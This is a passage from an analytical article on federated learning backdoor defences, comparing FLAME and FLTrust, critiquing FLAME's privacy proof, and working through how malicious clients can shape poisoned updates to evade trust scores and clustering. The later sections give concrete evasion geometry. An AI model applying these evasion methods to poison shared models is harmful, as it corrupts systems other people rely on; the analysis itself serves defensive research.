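Only FLAME and the median stopped the backdoor on all three datasets, but the median lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 42 points. On that dataset, Krum, FoolsGold and Auror raised backdoor accuracy from 81.9% with no defence to 100%. They removed many honest updates but not enough malicious ones, so the attacker's share of the average grew. FoolsGold works on Reddit because users' data, and therefore their honest updates, differ a great deal, while AFA works on CIFAR-10 because the honest clients there hold similar data.

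The table has no row for FLTrust. Nguyen and colleagues mention it only to object that it needs a clean root dataset, so their paper does not directly compare it with FLAME.

The FLAME paper also tests whether a naive combination of clustering, clipping and noise would be enough. On CIFAR-10, K-means combined with a fixed clipping bound of 1.0 and fixed noise of σ = 0.01 gave a backdoor accuracy of 51.9% and a main task accuracy of 60.24%, compared with 0% and 89.87% for FLAME in the same scenario. The paper concludes that FLAME's adaptive settings matter. However, the naive version differs from FLAME in all three steps, and K-means may account for most of the failure, since Auror also relies on it and did not stop the backdoor on any dataset.

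### The claim of a proof

Nguyen and colleagues go beyond experiments and claim to prove that their noise makes the global model "backdoor-free". The argument rests on differential privacy, a mathematical standard that people designed to stop the output of a computation from revealing whether any one record was in the data. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one element and any set O of possible outputs,

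Pr[M(D₁) ∈ O] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ O] + δ

When ε and δ are small, training on either dataset produces nearly the same models with nearly the same probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues treat one dataset as clean and the other as poisoned, and argue that if training produces almost the same models from both, the poison has had no effect.

The argument is sound when ε is small. If we ignore δ and clean training would produce a backdoored model one time in a billion, poisoned training with ε = 0.1 could produce one at most 1.1 times in a billion. But Nguyen and colleagues set ε to 3,705 for images, 395 for device traffic and 4,191 for next-word prediction, which they describe as standard parameters. Even with ε = 395, the smallest of these, the inequality limits the probability of a backdoored model only to about 10¹⁶². Since no probability can exceed 1, the inequality doesn't rule out poisoned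 training producing a backdoored model every time.

Even these values do not follow from the noise. To set λ, Nguyen and colleagues use the formula

λ = (1/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

whose standard proof covers only ε below 1. The reason for the limit lies in a quantity called the privacy loss, the logarithm of how much more probable the published model is under one dataset than under the other. To guarantee a given ε, the loss must stay below ε except with a probability of about δ. Let Δ be the sensitivity, the furthest that changing the data can move the model. With normally distributed noise, the loss has an average of Δ²/(2σ²) and a standard deviation of Δ/σ. Write c for the square root in the formula, so that σ = cΔ/ε. The average loss is then

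ε²/(2c²)

For ε below 1, this term is tiny compared with ε, and the proof can absorb it. But the term grows with the square of ε and becomes larger than ε once ε exceeds 2c². With FLAME's settings, c is about 4, so this happens when ε is around 30.

| Task | λ | ε according to the formula | Average privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.001 | 3,705 | 500,000 |
| Device traffic | 0.01 | 395 | 5,000 |
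| Next-word prediction | 0.001 | 4,191 | 500,000 |

The average loss is more than ten times the stated ε for device traffic and more than a hundred times for the other two, so the noise does not provide even the formula's nearly meaningless guarantee. Reaching ε = 1 by the same formula would take a λ of about 4, hundreds or thousands of times more noise than FLAME adds.

### Sensitivity and the missing factor of n

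These figures take the sensitivity to be S, as Nguyen and colleagues do. The way they arrive at S contains a mistake. They imagine adding separate noise to each client's model, with a standard deviation of λΔᵢ where Δᵢ is that model's sensitivity, and then averaging the n models. The variance of the noise in the average is

σ² = λ² × (1/n²) × (Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²)

They then replace everything after λ² by S². If every Δᵢ equals S, however, the sum in brackets is nS², and dividing it by n² leaves

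S²/n

With 100 clients, the derivation calls for noise with a standard deviation of λS/10, but FLAME adds ten times that, λS. The error probably comes from an earlier line, where the variance of the average has 1/n in place of 1/n². The larger amount is still sufficient, but Nguyen and colleagues also present it as minimal, which contradicts their own derivation.

A different calculation gives the guarantee that the noise could provide. If the server accepts 100 clients and one is malicious, clipping limits that client's share of the average to 0.01 × S. At λ = 0.01, this equals the size of the noise, and the average privacy loss is only 0.5, a meaningful limit for a single round. If 40 of the 100 clients are malicious, the attacker can move the average by 0.4 × S, and the average loss rises to 800. At λ = 0.001, the setting for images and text, even one malicious client gives an average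 loss of 50. The losses also add up over the rounds of training. The calculation makes FLAME look stronger than it is, because it ignores the attacker's ability to influence the median and which clients the filter accepts.

### What the theorem leaves out

Nguyen and colleagues define "backdoor-free" as having enough differential privacy, so even with a small ε, their theorem would set no upper limit on backdoor accuracy, which is what matters to someone running the system. Their definition of differential privacy also compares datasets that differ in one element, while a poisoned dataset may differ from the clean one in thousands. They note that the definition extends to such cases, but the guarantee weakens with every extra element, and the theorem does not account for this.

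A second theorem is meant to explain why filtering and clipping allow the server to use less noise. It holds that backdoored models have high sensitivity if they point far from the honest ones or have large parameters. Nguyen and colleagues prove it only for linear models, whose output is the inner product of the parameters w and the input x:

f(w; x) = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Changing either the length of w or the angle changes the output, and they take this change as a sign of high sensitivity. For neural networks they say that such a proof is an open problem even when all the data sit in one place, and they rely on the noise test instead. Every model in their main experiments is a neural network.

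The argument also treats sensitivity as a property of one trained model, but FLAME defines it as the largest change in a training method's output that altering one element of the data can cause. A single model has no sensitivity in that sense, however large its parameters are. The case for FLAME's noise therefore rests on the experiments.

### Disputed attacks on FLAME

FLAME relies on clipping and noise to limit the malicious updates that its filter misses, so an attack that gets past the filter may still fail. Several attack studies have claimed success against FLAME, but Nguyen and colleagues dispute that those studies tested it properly.

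*FTA* (2023) proposes a backdoor attack with flexible triggers and reports that it reached backdoor accuracy above 99% against FLAME within 50 rounds on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. *FTA* describes FLAME as "cluster-based filtering" and attributes the result to the high cosine similarity between malicious and honest updates. That similarity would explain how the malicious updates pass the filter, but not how the backdoor survives clipping and noise. The result is therefore evidence against the complete FLAME defense only if the server also clipped the updates and added noise.

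*3DFed* describes an attack framework that combines constrained training, noise masks and decoy models, and claims to evade detection by FLAME and several other defences. Nguyen and colleagues concede that some malicious models will go undetected, so evading detection alone would not show that FLAME fails. To show that an attack defeats the whole system, researchers would need to report backdoor accuracy after clipping and noise.

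In an extended version of the FLAME paper, Nguyen and colleagues replied that such studies, including *3DFed*, had not fully understood or correctly applied FLAME's principles. They also called the evaluations incomplete and the results selectively chosen, and concluded that FLAME repels the attacks. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, so neither account is conclusive.

Clipping and noise stopped the malicious models that had passed the filter by blending in with benign ones, but that test used device traffic, for which Nguyen and colleagues set the noise factor λ to 0.01. They set it to 0.001 for image models like those in *FTA*, so the protection may not carry over.

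## How accurately the two methods tell malicious clients from unusual honest ones

FLAME can stop a backdoor even when its filter accepts malicious models, so low backdoor accuracy is weak evidence that the filter identified the right clients. Correct identification matters to honest clients, because the global model learns nothing from their updates if the filter rejects them, and to an operator deciding whether to exclude a client permanently.

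### Counting correct and mistaken rejections

Suppose ten clients take part in a round, two of them malicious, and a filter rejects four: both malicious clients and two honest ones. A rejected malicious client is a true positive, and a rejected honest client is a false positive. An accepted malicious client is a false negative, and an accepted honest client is a true negative. Researchers combine these counts into several measures:

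- **Precision** is the share of rejected clients that are malicious, here 2/4 or 50%.
- **Recall**, also called the true positive rate, is the share of malicious clients that the filter rejects, here 2/2 or 100%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of honest clients that the filter rejects, here 2/8 or 25%.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all clients that the filter classifies correctly, here 8/10 or 80%.

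Accuracy can mislead when few clients are malicious. With two malicious clients out of ten, a filter that accepted all ten would also score 80% without detecting either.

### What FLAME's detection figures mean

Nguyen and colleagues report a "true positive rate" for FLAME's filter but compute it as TP/(TP + FP), which is precision. Their "true negative rate" is the share of accepted models that are honest, usually called negative predictive value. The table gives their figures for the constrain-and-scale attack under the usual names.

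| Dataset | Precision | Honest share of accepted models |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 22.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 86.2% |
| Device traffic | 59.5% | 100% |

On Reddit, the filter caught every malicious client, since every model it accepted was honest. The 22.2% is the malicious share of the clients it rejected, not its recall, and the other 78% were honest. The honest share of rejected clients was 76% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on device traffic.

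The number of malicious clients can be calculated from the same paper's figures for Krum, which rejects every update but one. On Reddit, the update it kept was malicious, as were 9.1% of those it rejected. With 100 clients in a round, that is nine of the 99 rejected, so ten clients were malicious in total. To reject all ten with a precision of 22.2%, FLAME must have rejected 45 clients, including 35 of the 90 honest ones. The same calculation for device traffic gives 25 malicious clients and 42 rejections, so FLAME rejected 17 of the 75 honest clients.

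On CIFAR-10, FLAME's filter accepted some malicious clients and rejected some honest ones. Only 23.8% of the models it rejected were malicious, as were 13.8% of those it accepted. Because FLAME always accepts more than half of the clients, these rates mean that it caught at most about 62% of the malicious ones.

FLAME's precision was much higher, at 95.2%, in the test that divided 40 malicious clients among several backdoors, apparently because there were more malicious clients to reject. That precision corresponds to rejecting 42 clients, of which 40 were malicious and two were honest. The filter also rejected 42 clients when 25 were malicious, so it seems to have kept 58 of the 100 clients in both tests. FLAME would behave this way if its software stopped adding clients to the cluster soon after reaching a majority.

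Other defences told malicious clients from honest ones more accurately on some datasets. FoolsGold rejected all the malicious clients and no honest ones on Reddit, and AFA did the same on CIFAR-10, but each failed to stop the backdoor on the other two datasets.

### Stopping an attack without finding the attackers

A filter with poor precision can still protect the model, because an average of 55 honest updates contains no backdoor even if the server also excluded other honest clients. Poor recall can also be harmless if the malicious updates that the filter misses are weak or a later step limits their effect.

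The most extreme case in the FLAME paper is a test in which 80 of 200 clients were malicious and made their models resemble honest ones. Only 5.68% of the models the complete system rejected were malicious (its precision), and only a third of those it accepted were honest. These percentages imply that it rejected about five of the 80 malicious clients and about 83 of the 120 honest ones. Rejecting 88 clients at random would have caught about 35 malicious ones. Clipping and noise still kept backdoor accuracy at 0%.

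### What a trust score of zero means

Cao and colleagues measure the final model's error rate and the backdoor's success, but do not report how many malicious or honest clients scored zero. FLTrust considers only updates with a positive score, so one can treat a zero as its equivalent of a rejection. Cao and colleagues nevertheless write that FLTrust considers all updates, in contrast to earlier rules that leave some out.

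An honest client can score zero for several reasons. One is that once the model fits the client's data well, the client's update is mostly noise from the random choice of examples in its training batch. An update of pure noise would point more than 90 degrees away from the server's update, and so score zero, about half the time.

A positive trust score also doesn't show that a client is honest. When five of ten clients flipped labels in tests by Perifanis and Pavlidis, the malicious clients had an average trust score of 0.285 over 50 rounds. They had relabelled only 21.4% of the circle images, so their updates came mostly from ordinary training. FLTrust reduced their share of the weight, as designed, but a server that flagged only clients with a score of zero would often have treated them as honest.

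### Honest clients with rare data

Unusual data can make an honest client look like an attacker. Suppose a model has three parameters, one score for each of the classes A, B and C, and starts by giving each class a probability of one third. Training on an example raises the score of its own class by 2/3 of the learning rate and lowers the other two by 1/3 of it. A client whose examples all belong to class C therefore sends an update in the direction (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3).

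Under FLTrust, suppose the server's batch holds equal numbers of A and B examples and no C. The server update is then (1/6, 1/6, −1/3), exactly opposite to the client's, so the cosine similarity is −1. The honest client scores zero, the same as a client that deliberately reversed its update. Even a balanced root dataset will sometimes produce a batch with a class missing. If the root dataset has ten examples of each of ten classes and the server draws 32 of them, at least one class is missing in about one round in six. Greater bias in the root data makes this more common. When Cao and colleagues drew every root example from a single class, FLTrust's error rate rose to between 0.34 and 0.90 with no attacker.

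Suppose six of ten honest clients hold only class A and the other four hold only class C, and the cosine distance between their updates is zero within each group and 1.5 between groups. FLAME needs a cluster of at least six, so it keeps the A clients and rejects the C clients. The same happens in every round, so the model never learns class C. Real networks share most of their parameters among classes, so honest updates are seldom this far apart, but FLAME still tends to reject clients whose data differ from the majority's.

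Such harm is easy to overlook. If class C made up 2% of the test examples, losing it entirely would lower main task accuracy by at most two points. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues reports accuracy separately for clients with rare data, so the size of this loss can't be determined from their overall figures.

Nguyen and colleagues' test with varying skew does not settle how well FLAME tells malicious clients from unusual honest ones. They divided the CIFAR-10 clients into ten groups, one for each class, and gave each client a fixed fraction of images from its group's class and the rest at random. When that fraction was low, the filter accepted only honest models, but when it was very high, the filter accepted some malicious ones. Main task accuracy barely fell, but they tested only one round, and by then the global model could already recognize all ten classes. The test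 therefore does not show what happens when the filter keeps rejecting the clients who hold one of those classes.

### Both methods in one test

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of the two methods as detectors. It also proposes a competing defence, SafeFL, in which the server generates synthetic data from the history of the global model and compares the errors of clients' models on that data. Minghong Fang worked on both this paper and FLTrust, so the comparison is not fully independent of FLTrust.

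The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and non-IID data with p = 0.5. All clients took one training step in each of 1,500 rounds, and the malicious ones attacked in every round. The attacks included the Trim attack, a scaled backdoor, the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), mixtures in which half of the malicious clients used one attack and half another, and an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the system. A client counted as flagged if FLAME left it out of the cluster or if its update had zero or negative cosine similarity with FLTrust's server update.

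Dou and colleagues appear to have swapped the names of their two error rates. In one test, they report that FLDetector had an accuracy of 0.70, a false positive rate of 1.00 and a false negative rate of 0. A detector that flagged all 70 honest clients could have an accuracy of at most 0.30, while one that flagged nobody would have an accuracy of exactly 0.70. The table swaps the two rates back, which makes them consistent with every accuracy figure for FLAME and FLTrust on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the percentage of clients flagged, averaged over all rounds.

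| Attack | FLAME, honest | FLAME, malicious | FLTrust, honest | FLTrust, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | – | 18 | – |
| Trim | 28 | 91 | 15 | 84 |
| Scaled backdoor | 20 | 93 | 18 | 59 |
| DBA | 23 | 93 | 20 | 79 |
| Trim and DBA | 25 | 96 | 11 | 85 |
| Scaled backdoor and DBA | 16 | 100 | 22 | 71 |
| Adaptive | 18 | 66 | 27 | 63 |

FLAME caught more of the malicious clients under every attack, but it also usually flagged more honest ones. With no attacker, FLAME flagged 43% of honest clients on CIFAR-10 and between 35% and 44% on the five datasets that Dou and colleagues used. FLTrust flagged between 11% and 25%.

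FLAME rejected about as many clients when some were malicious as when none were. It rejected between 41 and 47 of the 100 clients in total under every attack except the adaptive one, compared with 43 when all were honest. This matches the pattern in Nguyen and colleagues' figures. Many of the honest clients it rejected lay just outside the tightest majority and probably had nothing unusual about their data.

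Neither method reliably detected malicious clients under the adaptive attack. FLTrust classified 70% of clients correctly, no better than flagging nobody, and half of the clients it flagged were honest. FLAME classified 77% correctly. The better of SafeFL's two versions scored at least 95% on CIFAR-10 throughout, though SafeFL's designers ran the test.

The two methods compare differently in their final models than in their detection figures. FLAME held backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 3% and 6%, while under FLTrust it ranged from 20% to 45%. Without an attack, main task accuracy was 72% under FLAME and 81% under FLTrust. The noise FLAME adds and the honest updates it rejected could explain this gap.

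A test on STL-10 shows most clearly that classifying more clients correctly doesn't always protect the model better. Under the scaled backdoor attack, FLTrust classified 89% of clients correctly and FLAME 80%, but backdoor accuracy was 45% with FLTrust and 5% with FLAME. FLAME caught every malicious client but also flagged 29% of honest ones. FLTrust flagged only 5% of honest clients but missed a quarter of the malicious ones, which were enough to plant the backdoor.

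Some of these results are hard to reconcile with one another or with earlier work. FLAME's main task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher under five of the six attacks, at 77 to 80%, than with no attack. Dou and colleagues' table of results for different numbers of clients has identical rows for two different attacks. They also measured a backdoor accuracy of 45% for the scaled backdoor against FLTrust on CIFAR-10, while Cao and colleagues had measured 2% with the same kind of network, number of clients and number of rounds. The later test had 30% malicious clients instead of 20% and a far higher learning rate, but neither paper isolates the cause of the difference. Differences of a few percentage points in this comparison should therefore not carry much weight.

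### Why the rankings change

Changing only the share of malicious clients can reverse which of the two methods is more accurate. The table, again from Dou and colleagues, gives the percentage of clients that each method classified correctly under the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10.

| Malicious clients | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 57 | 68 | 74 | 77 | 82 |
| FLTrust | 80 | 76 | 74 | 70 | 62 |

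FLAME becomes more accurate as the share of malicious clients grows because it always rejects a large group of clients, and more of those rejections are then correct. FLTrust doesn't reject a large group by default. It becomes less accurate because the attack gives many malicious updates a positive cosine similarity to the server's update, so more of them pass as attackers are added. Testing only at 10% malicious clients would therefore favor FLTrust, and testing only at 40% would favor FLAME.

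More skewed data did not make either method less accurate. Under the mixture of Trim and DBA, FLAME's accuracy rose from 74% with IID data to 83% at p = 0.9, and FLTrust's stayed between 84% and 88%. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, found that their filter did worse on very skewed data. The amount of local training may explain the difference. After one step on a batch of 64 examples, honest updates already differ a great deal by chance, so skewed data may add less variation than it does after longer training.

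The ranking of the defences also depends on the type of attack, and many evaluations cover only some types. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers usually test defences against data poisoning and model poisoning separately. In *XFED*, which tested untargeted attacks, FLTrust held up where almost every other defence failed, but Dou and colleagues found that FLTrust did worst against backdoors. *XFED* also reports that FoolsGold did badly on MNIST with few malicious clients, improved as their number grew, and then got worse again.

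*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested methods closely related to FLTrust and FLAME. Thirty clients with non-IID data trained for 100 rounds on human activity recognition from sensors, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. No defence was best in every case.

FreqFed, which resembles FLAME, runs HDBSCAN on a compressed version of the updates and keeps the largest cluster. It withstood two attacks used separately, but its clustering failed when half of the attackers used one and half used the other. The clustering also failed under another attack when only 10% of the clients were malicious, because HDBSCAN tended to group the malicious updates with the honest ones. A defence that works with 40% malicious clients may therefore still be unsafe at 10%.

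Balance, which resembles FLTrust, accepts an update if it is close enough to one that the server computes on its own 100 examples. It avoided the worst failures under several untargeted attacks, but one backdoor attack affected it more when used alone than when mixed with another attack. To address this instability, Yue and colleagues have the server run several defences in each round and choose the result with the lowest error on its own data. This protected the model more evenly, but it took about five times as much computing time as FreqFed on CIFAR-10 and does not try to identify the attackers.

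### Whether to ban a client

In their tests, Dou and colleagues ignore a flagged client for only one round, as FLTrust and FLAME do. They reason that malicious clients may attack in some rounds and behave honestly in others, and that permanent removal could shut out honest clients.

The error rates support that caution, especially when attackers are rare. Against the mixture of Trim and DBA, FLAME caught 96% of malicious clients and flagged 25% of honest ones, while FLTrust caught 85% and flagged 11%. The table below shows how precision would fall as malicious clients became rarer if those rates stayed the same.

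| Malicious clients | FLAME's precision | FLTrust's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62% | 77% |
| 10% | 30% | 46% |
| 1% | 4% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

If 0.1% of clients were malicious, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a realistic upper limit for data poisoning, fewer than one in a hundred flagged clients would be malicious. FLAME would probably do worse than the table suggests, because it flagged even more honest clients when there was no attack.

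If FLTrust flagged each honest client in 18% of rounds, independently of earlier rounds, banning clients at their first flag would remove 86% of the honest ones within ten rounds. An operator could instead ban only clients with many flags, which would protect those who were merely unlucky with a batch. But an honest client with rare data would still collect flags steadily, because its update points the wrong way for the same reason in every round, while an attacker who attacked only occasionally would collect few.

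Using a client's history does not guarantee more accurate detection either. FLDetector, which checks whether each client's updates are consistent over time, classified only 65% of clients correctly on CIFAR-10 when all of them were honest.

Leaving out an honest client's update for one round does the client little harm if it happens only occasionally, and neither method's output is enough to justify a much harsher response. Before banning a client, an operator would need evidence about the client itself, such as proof that its software had been altered or that one person was running hundreds of accounts. In a cross-silo system, where the flagged client may be a hospital, the operator can also ask what is different about its patients.

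## Malicious updates shaped to pass the check in a single round

An attacker who knows how the server treats updates can turn the attack into a constrained choice. Among all the updates the server would accept, the attacker looks for the ones that do the most harm. For malicious updates u₁ to uₘ, the problem is to

maximise the harm done by the combined update, subject to the server accepting u₁, …, uₘ

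A filter may catch every attack that researchers have tried and still accept other harmful updates, so a good detection rate does not by itself show that the model is safe. The model's safety depends on how much harm the accepted updates can do.

In FLTrust, the server's own update determines the region of accepted updates, so clients cannot change it in that round. Every update within 90 degrees of the server update gets some weight, whatever its length. In FLAME, the clients' updates, including malicious ones, jointly determine the region. An attacker can therefore shift the region as well as craft updates that fall inside it, but those updates must still have an effect after clipping and noise.

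### Turning away from the server update

Take a malicious update at an angle t to the server update g₀. Its trust score is cos t. After rescaling it has the length ‖g₀‖, of which a part cos t lies along the server's direction and a part sin t lies at right angles to it. Multiplying by the score gives the update's contribution before the server divides by the sum of all scores:

along the server's direction: cos t × cos t

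sideways: cos t × sin t

The sideways push equals half of sin 2t, so it is largest at 45 degrees.

| Angle to the server update | Trust score | Push along the server's direction | Sideways push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FLTrust gives a high trust score to an update that points close to the server's direction, but such an update moves the model little from where the server's own update would take it. An update at nearly 90 degrees to the server's pushes almost entirely sideways, but it gets almost no weight.

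The attackers' gain then depends on the honest clients' scores. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and send updates at 45 degrees to the server update, so that each scores 0.707, for a total of 14.1. If each of the 80 honest clients scores 0.1, their total is only 8, and the attackers hold 14.1/22.1, or about 64%, of the weight. The table repeats the calculation for other honest scores. Its last column gives the sideways push on the global model as a fraction of the server update's length.

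| Score of each honest client | Attackers' share of the weight | Sideways push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64% | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 0.14 |

An honest client can plausibly score 0.1, because an update from a single step on a small batch is mostly noise, and non-IID data lower the score further. If the server set a threshold high enough to exclude updates at 45 degrees, it would also exclude every honest client scoring 0.1.

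Dividing by the sum of the scores also changes the attackers' best angle, because a low score reduces their influence less when the honest clients score low too. In the example with honest scores of 0.1, the sideways push is largest at about 57 degrees, where it is 0.48, only slightly more than at 45 degrees. With no honest clients, the best angle approaches 90 degrees, as in the earlier example where an update with a score of 0.1 drove the model away from its optimum.

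The sideways part matters because it holds what clients know and the server does not. Suppose the honest updates agree on a second direction that the root dataset does not reveal, perhaps because it has few examples of some class. After rescaling, each honest update has a part of 0.1 along the server's direction and 0.3 along this second one, and the rest is noise that cancels. Without an attack, the model moves by 0.3 in the second direction. If the 20 malicious clients point their sideways push against it, the model moves by

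(80 × 0.1 × 0.3 − 20 × 0.5) / 22.1 = −0.34

The global model now moves against the honest clients' updates. But its movement along the server's direction grows from 0.1 to 0.49, because the malicious updates also point partly in that direction. A provider who checked progress only on the root dataset would probably think training had sped up.

An update that combines ordinary learning with a backdoor can also score well for the ordinary part while carrying the backdoor in a component perpendicular to the server's update. Rescaling limits how large that component can be in a single update.

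### Attackers who cannot see the server update

An attacker must know g₀ to aim an update at exactly 45 degrees from it, but the server does not send g₀ to anyone. The server also computes g₀ from a random batch of the root data in each round, so an outsider can only estimate it.

Malicious clients can estimate the server update by training honestly and averaging their results in private. In a simple model, every update, including the server's, is the sum of a signal that all of them share and independent noise, and the signal accounts for a tenth of the squared length. An honest client's update then has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the server update. Averaging the updates of twenty malicious clients cancels most of the noise and raises the similarity to about 0.26, although none of them has seen the server update.

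If the attackers now send an update 45 degrees away from their estimate, it scores about 0.19, still nearly twice an honest client's score. The 20 attackers then hold 32% of the weight, which is half of what they would hold with full knowledge but well above their 20% share of the clients.

The noise in the server update limits the estimate, so even perfect knowledge of the shared signal would give a score of only 0.32. This noise lowers the honest clients' scores in the same proportion, so it doesn't change any client's share. A larger root dataset would therefore make the server update more accurate without helping against these attackers. Less noisy honest updates would help, for instance from clients that train on larger batches.

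### The adaptive attack that FLTrust withstood

Cao and colleagues built their own adaptive attack by putting FLTrust's formula into the general framework of Fang and colleagues. If g is the global update without an attack and g′ the update with one, the attacker chooses the malicious updates to maximise

sᵀ(g − g′)

where s holds the sign of each entry of g. The expression adds up how far the attack pushes each parameter against the direction in which it would have moved. The attacker has full knowledge here, including the server update and every honest update.

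Since the formula has no convenient derivative, Cao and colleagues search by trial and error. They start from the updates of the Trim attack and adjust them in random directions, checking whether the objective rises. In the original tests, the resulting attack barely raised FLTrust's error rate.

FLTrust is partly responsible for this. On non-IID MNIST, the same attack raised the median rule's error rate to 0.90, while the Trim attack, designed for that rule, raised it only to 0.43. The search can evidently produce very harmful updates, and FLTrust limited their effect. But there are several reasons to doubt that the search found the worst updates FLTrust would accept.

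With a representative root dataset, the adaptive attack's search did not measurably improve on the Trim attack it started from. The table gives FLTrust's error rate under the Trim attack and then under the adaptive attack, for root datasets with different shares of examples from one class.

| Dataset | No bias | Bias 0.6 | Bias 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.46 / 0.90 |
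| MNIST, non-IID | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.21 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| HAR | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.14 / 0.48 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.89 | 0.20 / 0.89 |

In the first column, the two attacks match to two decimal places on all six datasets. Either attacks can do little harm when the root data are good, or the search is too weak to find the ones that would. In the other columns, the search sometimes helps the attacker a great deal, so it works at least when the server update is a poor guide.

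The search can also miss a better attack. On IID MNIST at a bias of 0.6, the Krum attack did far more damage than the adaptive one, even though an attacker with full knowledge could have sent the Krum attack's updates.

The search was also short. Cao and colleagues allow each malicious client 100 random adjustments per round and say this is enough for the attack to converge. Their MNIST network has roughly 140,000 parameters or more, so 100 random directions cover less than 0.1% of the dimensions in which an update can vary. Such a search can level off far from the best attack.

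Even a perfect search would have optimised the wrong quantity, because the objective gives a change to an unimportant parameter the same weight as an equal change to one that strongly affects many predictions. The objective also covers only a single round and does not account for backdoors. The only backdoor tested was the scaled one, so that paper did not try an adaptive backdoor attack on FLTrust.

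Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist and list designing them as future work. Dou and colleagues' results give some support to that possibility, since their backdoors partly survived FLTrust without being tuned to its trust scores.

### Hiding in FLAME's majority

FLAME accepts an update if it belongs to the dense group that holds more than half the clients. An attacker can put malicious updates at the centre of that group.

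The model of signal and noise used above shows why. Two honest updates with a cosine similarity of 0.1 have a cosine distance of 0.9. If 20 malicious clients train honestly and average their updates, that average has a distance of only 0.74 from a typical honest update, because it contains less noise. If they then submit an update 45 degrees away from the average, the distance is still only 0.81. The malicious update stays closer to the honest updates than those are to one another until the angle reaches about 67 degrees.

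HDBSCAN joins the closest points first. If the malicious clients all send the same update, they form a tight group immediately. The honest clients then join this group one by one at a distance of about 0.81, before any two honest clients would have joined each other at 0.9, so the majority cluster grows around the malicious clients.

Attackers gain more from passing FLAME's filter when it keeps fewer clients. Suppose that 20 of 100 clients are malicious and all 20 pass. If the software stops adding clients once it has a majority, it keeps 51, and the attackers make up 39% of the average. If it keeps everyone, they make up 20%. The stricter rule would nearly double the attackers' influence because all the clients it rejects are honest.

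The model assumes that honest updates are very noisy. When they closely resemble one another, a malicious update can turn away from them much less before it stands out. The model also does not account for the possibility that limiting the turn to blend in weakens the backdoor.

A defence that penalises similarity, such as FoolsGold, would catch identical updates immediately. An attacker facing both kinds of check would have to make the malicious updates differ from one another while keeping them in the centre of the group.

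### FLAME's alignment test

The test with 80 malicious clients among 200, in which FLAME rejected mostly honest clients, was an attack on the clustering. When every malicious client poisons the same share of its data, the malicious models end up alike and a gap separates them from the honest ones. To fill that gap, Nguyen and colleagues had each malicious client poison a random share of its data, between 5% and 20%, so that some malicious models lay very near the honest ones and others linked these to the remaining malicious models.

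The table shows the results with clustering alone and with the complete method. Nguyen and colleagues report percentages, which correspond exactly to whole numbers of clients if two of the published figures have been swapped.

| | Malicious clients accepted | Honest clients accepted | Backdoor accuracy | Main task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering alone | 80 of 80 | 40 of 120 | 100% | 92% |
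| Complete FLAME | 75 of 80 | 37 of 120 | 0% | 100% |

Clustering alone did worse than no defense. It accepted every malicious client and rejected two thirds of the honest ones, which raised the malicious share of the average from 40% to 67%. The geometry above predicts this concentration, and here it happened with ordinary poisoned training.

The complete method brought backdoor accuracy to 0%, even though two thirds of the updates it averaged were malicious. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a malicious update tuned to look honest has less impact, and that the noise then averages it out. The claim of less impact is hard to reconcile with their own result that the aligned models reached 100% backdoor accuracy when clustering was the only defence. If the aligned models' updates were about as long as honest ones, clipping would have changed them little, so the noise was probably the main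 reason the backdoor failed.

The test is weak evidence about attackers who know the whole method. The threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the server's operations, but the attacker in this test used that knowledge only against the clustering. None of the adaptive tests used a backdoor designed to survive clipping or noise.

### Disguising updates with noise

In another test on device traffic, the attacker added random noise to the malicious models to make them harder to recognise. Nguyen and colleagues tried several noise levels and chose a standard deviation of 0.034, which changed the cosine distances with little loss of backdoor accuracy. FLAME still kept backdoor accuracy at 0% and main task accuracy at 100%.

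That failure is unsurprising, because FLAME looks for outliers and random noise moves an update away from all the others. Noise helps against a defence such as FoolsGold, which looks for suspicious similarity, because it makes malicious updates less like one another. For this model of about 507,000 parameters, noise of that size has a total length of about 24. Adding it to an update of length 10 would turn the update by about 67 degrees. If the filter accepted the result anyway, clipping would shrink the backdoor along with the noise.

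Nguyen and colleagues also had 40 malicious clients out of 100 each plant four backdoors at once, and FLAME removed all of them. Neither this attack nor the noise brings malicious updates closer to the honest majority, so of these tests, only the alignment test seriously challenged the clustering.

### Automating the search for an acceptable update

Attackers have usually balanced harm against stealth by hand. The constrain-and-scale attack, on which much of FLAME's evaluation rests, trains the malicious model on a weighted sum:

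loss = α × (error on the main task and the backdoor) + (1 − α) × (penalty for looking unusual)

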